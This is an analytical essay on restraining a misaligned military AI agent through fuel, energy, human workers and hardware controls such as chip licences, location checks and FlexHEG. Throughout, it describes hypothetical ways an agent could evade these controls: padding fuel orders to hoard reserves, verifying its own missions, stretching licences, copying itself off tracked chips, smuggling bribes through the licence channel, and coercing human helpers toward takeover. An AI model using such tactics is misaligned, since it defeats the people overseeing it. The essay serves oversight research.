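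Ukraine's supply and evacuation robots reduce its army's need for drivers, but the army now depends more on mechanics and on factory workers to replace lost robots. Ukraine ordered more than 22,000 robots in the first seven months of 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*. Many of these had probably not been delivered by the end of that period. Ukraine's robots completed about 86,000 supply and evacuation missions in the same months.

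Replacing drivers with robots makes it harder for a state to restrain an agent, because a driver can refuse to make the trip. A self-driving robot would deliver fuel or ammunition to a misaligned fleet just as it would to a loyal one. People still load the robot at the depot, charge its batteries and repair it, and they could refuse. In July 2026 an uncrewed Ukrainian boat carried an armed robot to a Russian-held spit and released it onto the shore. As machines take over more of the supply chain, the people who could refuse work further from the weapon and may not know where their cargo is going.

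### Energy

Stored diesel can power most data centres and bases for days. A small nuclear reactor could power them for years. The Pentagon's Project Pele is building a reactor that fits into shipping containers and should produce one to five megawatts for at least three years without refuelling. The company BWXT began making the reactor's core in July 2025. A presidential order of May 2025 required the US Army to have a reactor running at an American base by the end of September 2028.

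One megawatt would run about eight of the 120-kilowatt chip cabinets described earlier, or somewhat fewer if it also had to power their cooling. A planning agent on such a supply would depend on the reactor's operators instead of fuel lorries. The state could no longer stop the agent by waiting for its fuel to run out, but it could still have the reactor shut down in seconds as long as its own people ran it.

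In October 2025, Russia announced that its nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, had flown 14,000 km in about 15 hours, and that it had tested Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-powered torpedo. Nobody can stop weapons like these by withholding fuel after launch. Neither is an autonomous agent in the sense used here, since people choose the targets, but an agent could control similar machines.

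Anyone with enough land can use solar power. Running one 120-kilowatt cabinet day and night would take 600 kilowatts of panels, assuming they average a fifth of their rated output. At 200 watts per square metre, the panels would cover 3,000 square metres, less than half a football pitch. The cabinet would also need about 1.7 megawatt-hours of batteries for a 14-hour night. A military base could easily fit all of this. A 100-megawatt data centre would need 2.5 square kilometres of panels, and probably several times that area of land, which would be hard to hide.

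Small drones need very little energy. One 400-watt solar panel produces about two kilowatt-hours on a sunny day, enough to charge a Mavic 3 some 25 times. Docking stations on sale today can recharge a drone without anyone handling it. Jets and large ships have no comparable alternative to supplied fuel, so the state can still ground or strand them by withholding it.

### Planning

An agent that decides who receives supplies can influence its own supply. Militaries use AI to forecast demand for parts and fuel, and people then approve the orders. If those people approve nearly everything, the forecast largely determines what is ordered.

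Suppose a supply agent orders fuel for a drone fleet and asks for 5% more than the fleet burns, an error small enough to look normal. After 40 days, the fleet has two extra days of fuel. In the earlier example, a fleet with two days of fuel stopped on day 5. With four days of fuel, it would stop on day 7, even though the state had done nothing differently. The agent could build up this reserve without hacking anything or disobeying an order.

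Ukrainian units already earn points for verified missions and spend them on drones and other equipment in an online market. According to Ukrinform, every ground-robot mission in the October count was recorded in Delta, the battlefield software, and verified by specialists at Brave1, the government's defence-technology agency. People run this system, but at 1,000 missions a day, the obvious next step is to let software verify the missions. An agent that both carried out missions and verified them could then award itself supplies.

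War makes it more tempting to hand supply work over to AI. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that long conflicts weaken the institutions of fragile states, which may then use AI in place of people for intelligence, coordination and decisions. They call this plausible but dependent on circumstances, and say the effect could reverse if AI supports human officials instead of replacing them. They describe their wider argument about loss of control as the most speculative part of the paper. But a state short of trained supply officers has an obvious reason to automate their work, and it would also have few people to check for errors such as a fuel order that is 5% too high.

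### What it would take to need nobody

Each of these changes either lets a system run longer without resupply or makes it depend on different people, but none removes the need for people altogether. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, tried to define the point at which AI systems would no longer need people. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she described a "completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems with enough chips, factories, power stations and robots to go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

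To do without human suppliers entirely, the machines would need far more than a reactor and a full depot. They would have to repair the power supply and the buildings, mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips onto them and build new data centres. They would also have to find new materials when the old ones ran short, and prepare for dangers such as solar storms. Cotra says AI clearly cannot do this today, but she forecasts that it might be able to within five years and more likely than not will be within ten.

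Cotra's definition depends on what people have built as well as how capable the AI is. A highly capable AI would not meet it if people still built and repaired the power stations and no robots were in place to take over. A government could therefore delay self-sufficiency by keeping people in certain jobs. Cotra doubts this would last. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate as soon as they can, and thinks regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay them by no more than a couple of years.

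A later essay in Planned Obsolescence defines three thresholds on the way to self-sufficiency. An industry reaches *adequacy* when machines can produce something without people, however little. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would hurt output more than removing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output. Cotra uses farming as an example of an industry that has reached none of them. Yields would fall by well over 90% without machines, but by 100% without people, because tractors do not plant crops by themselves.

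The table gives invented figures for AI production, the whole chain that makes and powers AI systems. People and AI working together produce 100 units.

| Stage | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 1 | 50 |
| Parity | 40 | 35 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 5 |

Adequacy alone may not sustain an AI population, because machines wear out. At the 9% failure rate used earlier, a population running on 10,000 chips would lose 900 a year. If automated factories could make only 100 a year, the population would shrink even though the factories had passed the adequacy threshold. The population becomes self-sufficient when it can replace everything it loses, including the machines that make the replacements.

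Cotra applies the same thresholds to AI research, where she expects AI to reach them first. She thinks adequacy in research is very close and may already have passed unnoticed, since nobody would hand research over to AI the moment it became barely capable of it. Parity might follow about two years later, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI could learn physical skills from much less data, and automating production would then mainly require building enough robots. She expects that by the time production reached supremacy, every country would rely on a fully automated military and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

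### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks self-sufficient AI will take much longer. In a 2026 debate with Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk* (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*), he put the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

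Lee and Cotra disagree about what holds robots back. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object with exactly the right force, which is harder for robots than dancing. Cotra thinks the main problem is the software that controls the body, as it was with self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could suddenly make thousands of existing robots useful. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

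Cotra cited Google DeepMind's videos of general-purpose robots coping with small changes in their surroundings. She expects that technology to improve noticeably within a couple of years, and if it stagnated, she would expect the robot route to take longer. Lee thinks companies will mostly build specialised machines that do 95–99% of a job and pay people to do the rest. Ukraine's ground robots fit his expectations better. The National Guard's self-driving robot, for example, needed soldiers to scan its route beforehand and a crew to watch for mines and drones.

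A factory without people would need very reliable robots. A robot with a 99% chance of success at each step would finish a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time. With a 99.99% chance at each step, it would do so 99% of the time. Lee compares this to Waymo's self-driving software, which could handle 99% of situations ten years ago, although nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

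Lee's other main concern is wear. A human body can work for decades with food and rest, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a charge and need repair within days. Lee cites Starship, whose delivery robots are simple boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour. Six years ago, they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profit margins are the reasons.

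A rough calculation shows how much durability matters. Cotra suggested a starting point of about 10,000 humanoid robots a year and asked whether output would keep doubling each year. If it did, factories would have made about 10 million robots after ten years. If the robots lasted for years, most of them would be at work, which fits Cotra's view that an AI population of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. If each robot lasted only a week and nobody repaired it, fewer than 100,000 would be working at any time, even with factories making five million a year.

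Lee expects people would need 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. Starting at 10,000 robots a year and doubling annually would reach 100 million in 13 to 14 years. So the two estimates of how fast factories can grow are fairly close. The disagreement is over whether today's robots count as the start of the trend, and how many robots an AI population would need.

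Lee and Cotra also disagreed about know-how that nobody has written down. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know the quirks of particular machines. Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI on that work, because chips are in such short supply that automating it would be profitable. Cotra added that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn a missing skill from textbooks and by trial and error, though it would perform badly at first. Lee was not sure that automation would be so profitable, since factories have probably automated the routine tasks already and keep people for the unusual ones.

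Cotra also sees a route that doesn't require humanoid robots. Very intelligent AI might direct people and robots in laboratory work and invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability, but Lee thinks it could need a new kind of technology that would take decades to develop. Robotics results can't settle that disagreement, so her overall forecast could still be right even if robotic hands and motors improve slowly.

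### How many people an AI would need

AI systems may be able to do without nearly all human workers long before they can do without all of them. Cotra gives the example of an AI population that depends on a thousand workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever the AI tells them. The workers need no special training because the AI supplies the expertise. She argues that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, it might get by with a small group it had coerced or who had chosen to side with it.

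Lee agrees that AI could reach a stage like this a decade or more before it could do without people completely, but he thinks it would still need tens of millions of workers. A robot might do 99% of the work in a Chilean mine and still need a person on site for the rest. Other jobs, such as climbing telephone poles to replace cables, are just as scattered, so an AI could not put all its helpers in one town.

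Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. Lee did not dispute this, but nobody has made a careful count. Cotra would like someone to map the whole production chain, work out how many people each step needs and track how the number changes. This would help a state more than a forecast of full self-sufficiency, because it would show how many people would have to refuse for their refusal to be effective.

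An AI that needed 20 million helpers would have to recruit about one person in 400 worldwide, which would be impossible to do in secret. If it needed only 5,000, that would be about one person in 1.6 million, and many criminal organisations have recruited more than 5,000 people. In the earlier cases from Ukraine and Iran, some people sold registrations or stolen parts, and an AI that controlled bank accounts could also pay for these.

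A military agent with a short-term aim needs far fewer human helpers than a lasting AI population does. The staff of one data centre and the people who supply its power, perhaps a few hundred in all, might be enough to keep a planning agent running for a month. It would not need a chip factory, because very few of its chips would fail in that time. An agent that could fire missiles today would be dangerous even if it would stop working next week. Cotra says that AI might take control of the world while still depending on people for important physical work, and that nobody should wait for AI to become self-sufficient before putting safeguards in place.

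### Could an AI rebuild after losing its suppliers?

The AI Impacts essay argued that an AI that killed everyone would doom itself. If so, an AI that plans ahead has a reason to keep people alive until it no longer needs them.

The usual reply to the claim that an AI would need human suppliers is that it could start with very little equipment and gather more. In this scenario, all humans are dead, and a single AI about as clever as an outstanding human scientist has one chip, one solar panel and two robots that it controls remotely. The robots search houses and data centres for more chips and panels, and the AI uses each set to run another copy of itself. The robots also build more robots from spare parts. Solar panels last around 30 years, and the AI could make its chips last longer by keeping them cool and free of dust. This would give it decades to learn how to make replacements.

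It also would not have to recreate today's chip industry, which companies have designed to make chips cheaply in enormous numbers. An AI with no customers could use a slower method, such as electron-beam machines, which draw a chip's pattern line by line and are much simpler to build than the best commercial equipment. These machines are far too slow for a company that has to make a profit, but an AI could fill warehouses with them.

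Sceptics answer that the electricity grid would fail within days or weeks without people, and that an advanced AI would need far more power than a few rooftop panels provide. This objection is strong against an AI that needs a large data centre, but weaker against one that can run on a handful of chips, because that AI could disconnect some panels from the grid and wire them to car batteries. Many home solar systems switch themselves off when the grid goes down, but a competent electrician could bypass this, and presumably an AI with adequate robots could too.

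The early months would be the most dangerous for such an AI. Suppose it has two robots, and each has a 5% chance of being broken on any given day, independently of the other. Both would be broken on about one day in 400, with nothing left to repair them, so the AI would have only about a 40% chance of getting through a year. With five robots, the chance of all of them being broken on the same day during the year would be about one in 9,000. A shared weakness, such as a motor that none of them could replace, would make simultaneous failure more likely.

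The scenario also assumes robots that can strip a data centre and build other robots, an ability Cotra and Lee disagree about. It leaves out human opposition. An agent that turned on its suppliers would probably leave many of them alive, and they could easily shoot two robots collecting solar panels.

An agent could also be capable of seizing power stations and data centres without realising that it needed the engineers who ran them. It would do enormous damage and then stop when something broke. Its dependence on people would restrain it only if it understood that dependence in time.

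## Controls built into chips and weapons

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into a chip or device to limit who can use it, where, or for how long. If the mechanism makes a chip or weapon work only after somebody supplies a secret code, whoever holds the code controls an input that an agent cannot mine, manufacture or salvage. By contrast, robots can replace the driver of a fuel lorry, and a small reactor can replace the fuel.

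Automation does not wear this dependence away, but somebody has to design it in, and armed forces have to accept it.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

Armed forces have accepted similar controls before. A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone without the right code from arming or launching a nuclear weapon. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s, when allied units held many of its nuclear weapons in Europe with few American guards. The earliest were little more than combination locks on the firing system. Later ones encrypt information that the weapon needs to detonate properly, so bypassing the lock is not enough to make the weapon work.

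The lock disables only the bomb. An aircraft carrying a locked bomb can still take off, fly and land, so if no code arrives, the bomb stays inert and the crew returns to base.

The people who guard a nuclear weapon do not hold the code that unlocks it. The American president carries a card with codes that prove the president's identity to military commanders, who then send out the launch order. For land-based missiles, the order includes the unlock code. Two officers check the order against sealed codes in a safe with two locks, then turn separate keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both.

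A lock like this makes a weapon less ready whenever the code might not get through. American missile submarines had no such lock for decades because a submarine can be out of contact when it has to fire, and British ones still have none. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros into the 1970s so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denies this.

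Safety and readiness would conflict more in autonomous weapons than in nuclear ones, because a nuclear bomb can stay locked for its whole life, while an interceptor drone may have to launch within minutes, several times a night. A state would also have to keep the unlock codes from its planning agent, since a lock opens for any person or program that enters the right code.

### Checking where a chip is

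Most proposals for controls on AI chips aim to stop smugglers from taking advanced American chips to China. Two American reports set out many of the options in 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the research institute CNAS, estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full versions of these controls, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to carry them. A RAND report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues described chips that would slow down without a valid licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to working.

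Location verification is among the controls closest to deployment. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip returns it signed with its secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in Beijing or Shenzhen. Using several servers can narrow down its position.

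Researchers have built a rough version for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, put the cost at under $1 million for the chip's built-in software (firmware) and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers. They also note that it works only once a chip is connected in a data centre, so it misses chips that disappear on the way there. They add that a smuggler might manipulate the delays or take over one of the servers.

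The key is another weakness, because someone with physical access to the chip might extract it and leave a decoy to answer the challenges. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) tested an alternative that identifies each chip by tiny manufacturing differences. In the test, 24 Nvidia H200 chips ran a calculation whose result depends on those differences. A single run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs matched it every time.

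But each run took about 2.9 seconds, so anyone who could speed it up by 1% would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of more than 4,000 km. Tee and Happel recognise this problem and call for tests on more chips, over longer periods and against people trying to cheat.

Location checks would do little to help a state control its own agent, because a military usually knows where its data centres are. A misaligned agent would escape by copying its model to other computers, and the original chips would go on reporting the correct location.

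### Licences that run out

An expiring licence can stop a chip, whereas a location check only produces information. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computing. Once the chip has used that amount, it shuts down or slows until its operator gets another licence.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would sit all over the chip, each doing a simple job that the chip cannot do without, such as routing data. Every block would go through the same steps:

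1. It generates a random number and sends it to the authority that issues licences.
2. The authority signs the number with a secret key, producing a licence that is valid for that number only.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing its job and the chip fails.

Nobody can reuse an old licence, because the block generates a new number for each licence. The key that signs licences is never stored on the chip, so a thief cannot extract it from there. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

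The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. In a data centre this helps the state, because even a brief loss of power would stop the agent until the authority approved a restart. In a drone it would be a nuisance, since the crew would need a new licence every time they switched it on.

The allowance also counts operations instead of days, so an agent could stretch it by computing less. At a tenth of normal speed, an allowance meant for 30 days would last 300. A licence that expired on a fixed date would prevent this, but the chip would need a clock that the agent could not reset. Because each licence adds to the allowance, an agent could also build up a reserve by renewing early, unless the authority capped the total.

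Suppose a state issues its drones licences that expire on a set date, and the drones renew them so often that nearly the full term always remains. If the state stopped renewals, a misaligned fleet could keep operating for up to 30 days with 30-day licences, but for at most one day with one-day licences. If the fleet needed until day 4 to reach its aim and the state stopped renewals on day 2, one-day licences would stop the fleet by day 3, while 30-day licences might not stop it until day 32.

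The short licence also disables loyal weapons whenever something interrupts renewal for more than a day. The table assumes that the lengths of wartime interruptions follow an exponential distribution with an average of two days, so most are short and a few are long.

| Length of licence | Longest a misaligned fleet can run after renewal stops | Share of interruptions that ground a loyal fleet |
|---|---|---|
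| 1 day | 1 day | 61% |
| 3 days | 3 days | 22% |
| 7 days | 7 days | 3% |
| 30 days | 30 days | Less than one in a million |

With one interruption a month, one-day licences would ground the fleet about seven times a year, for an average of two days each time. Seven-day licences would ground it about once every three years. An enemy would try to cause these interruptions just before an attack, so even the lower rate could be too high.

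A 30-day licence adds no restraint to a drone fleet with two days of fuel. Licences are most useful for machines that other limits don't constrain. A planning agent powered by a reactor that needs no refuelling for three years would still stop within a day if it depended on one-day licences.

Licences shorten the agent's buffer but do not help the state notice that anything is wrong. If a server renews licences automatically, an agent that hides its aims will keep receiving them. Requiring a person's approval would be safer, though after a few hundred uneventful renewals the person might approve the next one without checking it.

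### Switching chips off from a distance

Petrie chose expiring licences because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to shielded chips in an unknown place. An agent that expected such a signal could also disconnect itself first. But if it disconnects from the authority that issues its licences, it will still stop when the current one expires.

Some designs would slow a chip instead of stopping it. According to Ansari, RAND's version would cut a chip without a valid licence to 1% of its normal performance. That would ruin an attempt to train a large model, but it might not disable a planning agent. A data centre with 10,000 chips at 1% could still do as much work as 100 chips at full speed, more than the 72 in one large server cabinet, although each answer would take longer. A state that wanted to stop an agent would therefore need the chips to halt completely.

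If a drone's only processor halted in flight, the drone would crash, perhaps on a town. Designers could have the licence checked before take-off, or lock only the weapon release and leave the flight controls working, as a permissive action link does. Air defence has no equally safe way to fail, because a battery that shuts down during a raid lets the missiles through.

### Rules for what a chip may run

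A simple licence stops every program on the chip, including ones the state still needs. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would allow more selective rules. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) presented the idea as a way to assure governments that nobody was evading AI rules. Petrie and Aarne (2025) worked out the engineering options in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, written for ARIA, a British research-funding agency.

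A FlexHEG device has two main parts. The guarantee processor monitors the AI chip and checks its work against a set of rules, and the secure enclosure protects both from tampering. If the aim is only to prove what the chip has done, the enclosure only needs to show that somebody opened it. If the rules also limit what the chip may do in future, the enclosure has to disable the chip permanently before an intruder can bypass the rules. The device accepts new rules only if enough of the parties named in advance approve them.

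The most useful rule for a state with a misaligned agent would allow chips to run only approved models. Petrie suggests that future off-switches could also do this. The state could withdraw approval from the faulty model and run a substitute on the same chips, which would make a cut-off much less damaging in wartime. Copies of the faulty model would also not run on any other chips that enforced the same list. The list would have to name permitted models instead of banned ones, because an agent could slightly alter a copy of itself to avoid matching a banned model.

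FlexHEG is still mostly a plan. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls its proposed uses "rough sketches" and says some may be impractical or undesirable. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites estimates from leading firms that hardware that can resist tampering by a powerful state would take 18 months to four years to develop.

Parts of the idea work on existing hardware. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and the company Mithril Security built a demonstration in which the owner of a confidential model leases it to an untrusted customer. It relies on secure areas already built into some Intel and Nvidia chips.

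| Control | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| Permissive action links | In service on nuclear weapons |
| Secret identity keys and signed firmware | In products, including Nvidia's H100 |
| Location verification by timing | Prototype on the H100; Nvidia is developing a product |
| Chip fingerprints | Test on 24 chips |
| Expiring licences for AI chips | On paper, though Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock |
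| Remote disablement of AI chips | On paper |
| FlexHEG | On paper, with early prototypes of some parts |

### The Chip Security Act and "kill switches"

The US Congress is close to requiring the mildest of these controls on exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. Congressional leaders want to include it in the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on exports to China. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last the leaders needed and that the final text could appear within days, though Congress would still have to pass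 it.

The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced chips that shows whether a chip has been illegally diverted. Periodic inspections would count, so the mechanism would not have to be part of the chip or able to switch it off. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a company could prepare for predictable inspections. In 2026 American prosecutors accused three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of something similar, showing inspectors dummy servers after sending the real ones to China.

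Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long. Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the bill became law this month, the mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030.

The bill's supporters say that smuggled chips threaten national security and that the technology to track them exists. Nvidia's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to journalists' questions. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen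 Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with its chips into China but said the company had obeyed the export rules, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

China suspects that tracking will lead to remote control. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chips it sold in China had tracking or shutdown features. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no back doors or kill switches, and argued that adding them would give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit. Nobody has published evidence of a kill switch in the H20. But China had some reason to worry about later chips, because Foster had said in May 2025 that he wanted chips to need a valid export licence to start. When Congress moved to put the three measures into the defence bill, Beijing called American chip restrictions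 a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Location checks would also miss remote use of chips, because the chips themselves stay where they should be. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott's concern that Chinese developers use American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

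None of this would restrain an American military agent. The bill covers chips that go to foreign countries or change hands there, not those American forces use at home. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 is also meant to stop suppliers from disabling the American military's AI without approval. If exported chips carried an off-switch, allied armies that used them would depend on Washington much as Ukraine's drone crews did in October.

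### Why armed forces might refuse

Commanders have good reason to oppose a feature that can disable their own weapons. They could seek a legal exemption, or accept the lock and make renewal automatic, which would weaken it about as much as setting its code to eight zeros.

A state could make the controls easier to accept by applying them first to planning agents in data centres on its own territory. These data centres have guards and several communications lines, and a courier can reach them by road, so even a one-day licence should rarely lapse by accident. Submarines and long-range drones could have longer licences or none. Licences also have a military benefit, because an enemy who captured a licensed drone could use it only until the licence expired.

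An enemy could also turn the control against the state by jamming renewals, bombing the office that issues them or destroying the keys. Petrie's remedies include keeping backup keys in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and issuing licences that last for days. Slow links would be enough, since a chip needs to send only about 10 kilobytes to request a licence. The 50-kilobit-per-second link that DARPA's drone-swarm developers had to use could carry that in under two seconds.

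The request channel also creates a risk, which Petrie notes for data centres with no outside connection. Ten kilobytes holds about 1,500 words. If an agent could write to the channel and had an accomplice at the other end, it might use the channel to send orders or bribes after engineers had cut its other links.

### Splitting the power to renew

A single official who could renew every licence would be an obvious target for bribery or deception, and could disarm the country by refusing to renew them. Petrie suggests requiring approval from several independent parties, similar to the two keys in a missile launch centre.

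Suppose five officials hold keys. In wartime, each has a 90% chance of being reachable when a renewal is due. If a misaligned agent seeks a licence it should not have, it has a 5% chance of deceiving or bribing each official, independently of the others.

| Approvals needed | A proper renewal succeeds | The agent obtains an improper one |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | More than 99.9% | 23% |
| Three of five | 99% | 0.1% |
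| All five | 59% | Less than one in a million |

Requiring three approvals instead of one reduces readiness very little and makes improper renewal about 200 times less likely. No official can disarm the force alone, since at least three of the five would have to refuse. The calculation is too favourable if one event can affect all five officials. A convincing fake intelligence report might deceive them all, and an attack on the capital might make them all unreachable.

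Ansari thinks many states would reject remote disablement if one government controlled it. Requiring several governments to agree might help, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes licences as a "pause button" for AI, but this depends on an issuing authority that everyone trusts, which rival armies would have trouble finding.

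### Old chips, tampering and small models

Chips already in use have no such locks. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding FlexHEG to new designs would take one to four years, and that those chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in leading AI work. An agent could therefore keep using unlocked chips for 3.7 to 7.9 years. Changing the firmware would be faster but less secure. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware is probably too weak, so a firmware change might also require new chips.

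Small drones could get built-in controls sooner because armies lose and replace these drones quickly. But many contain cheap commercial parts, often from China, whose makers have little reason to add another country's licences.

People who possess a chip have time and equipment to attack its protections. This is a severe problem for export controls, since the user may be a hostile government. It is less severe for a state's own data centre, where the agent would have to recruit a technician to tamper with the hardware. Ansari argues that controls can be breakable if inspectors can see that somebody has tried to break them. That works while people inspect the machines, but it would fail if robots under the agent's control did all the maintenance.

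Petrie's design also suits export controls better than restraining military agents. It is meant to prevent the unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips. An attacker who unlocked a few dozen at great expense would do little to undermine export controls, but those chips might be enough to run a planning agent.

These controls do not affect small models. Gupta and Reddie (2026) point out in *The LLM Mirage* that Ukraine uses models with only millions of parameters on Jetson Orin computers, which are about a fourteenth as powerful as an H200. They argue that rules based on computing power therefore do not cover many military uses of AI. A licence for data-centre chips would not affect a drone running such a model, though it could still stop a larger agent that coordinates thousands of these drones.

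A coded lock on the warhead would work on a drone regardless of which chip it carried. Such locks would be practical for large missiles made in a few factories, but a soldier who builds a small drone from parts in a front-line workshop can leave the lock out.
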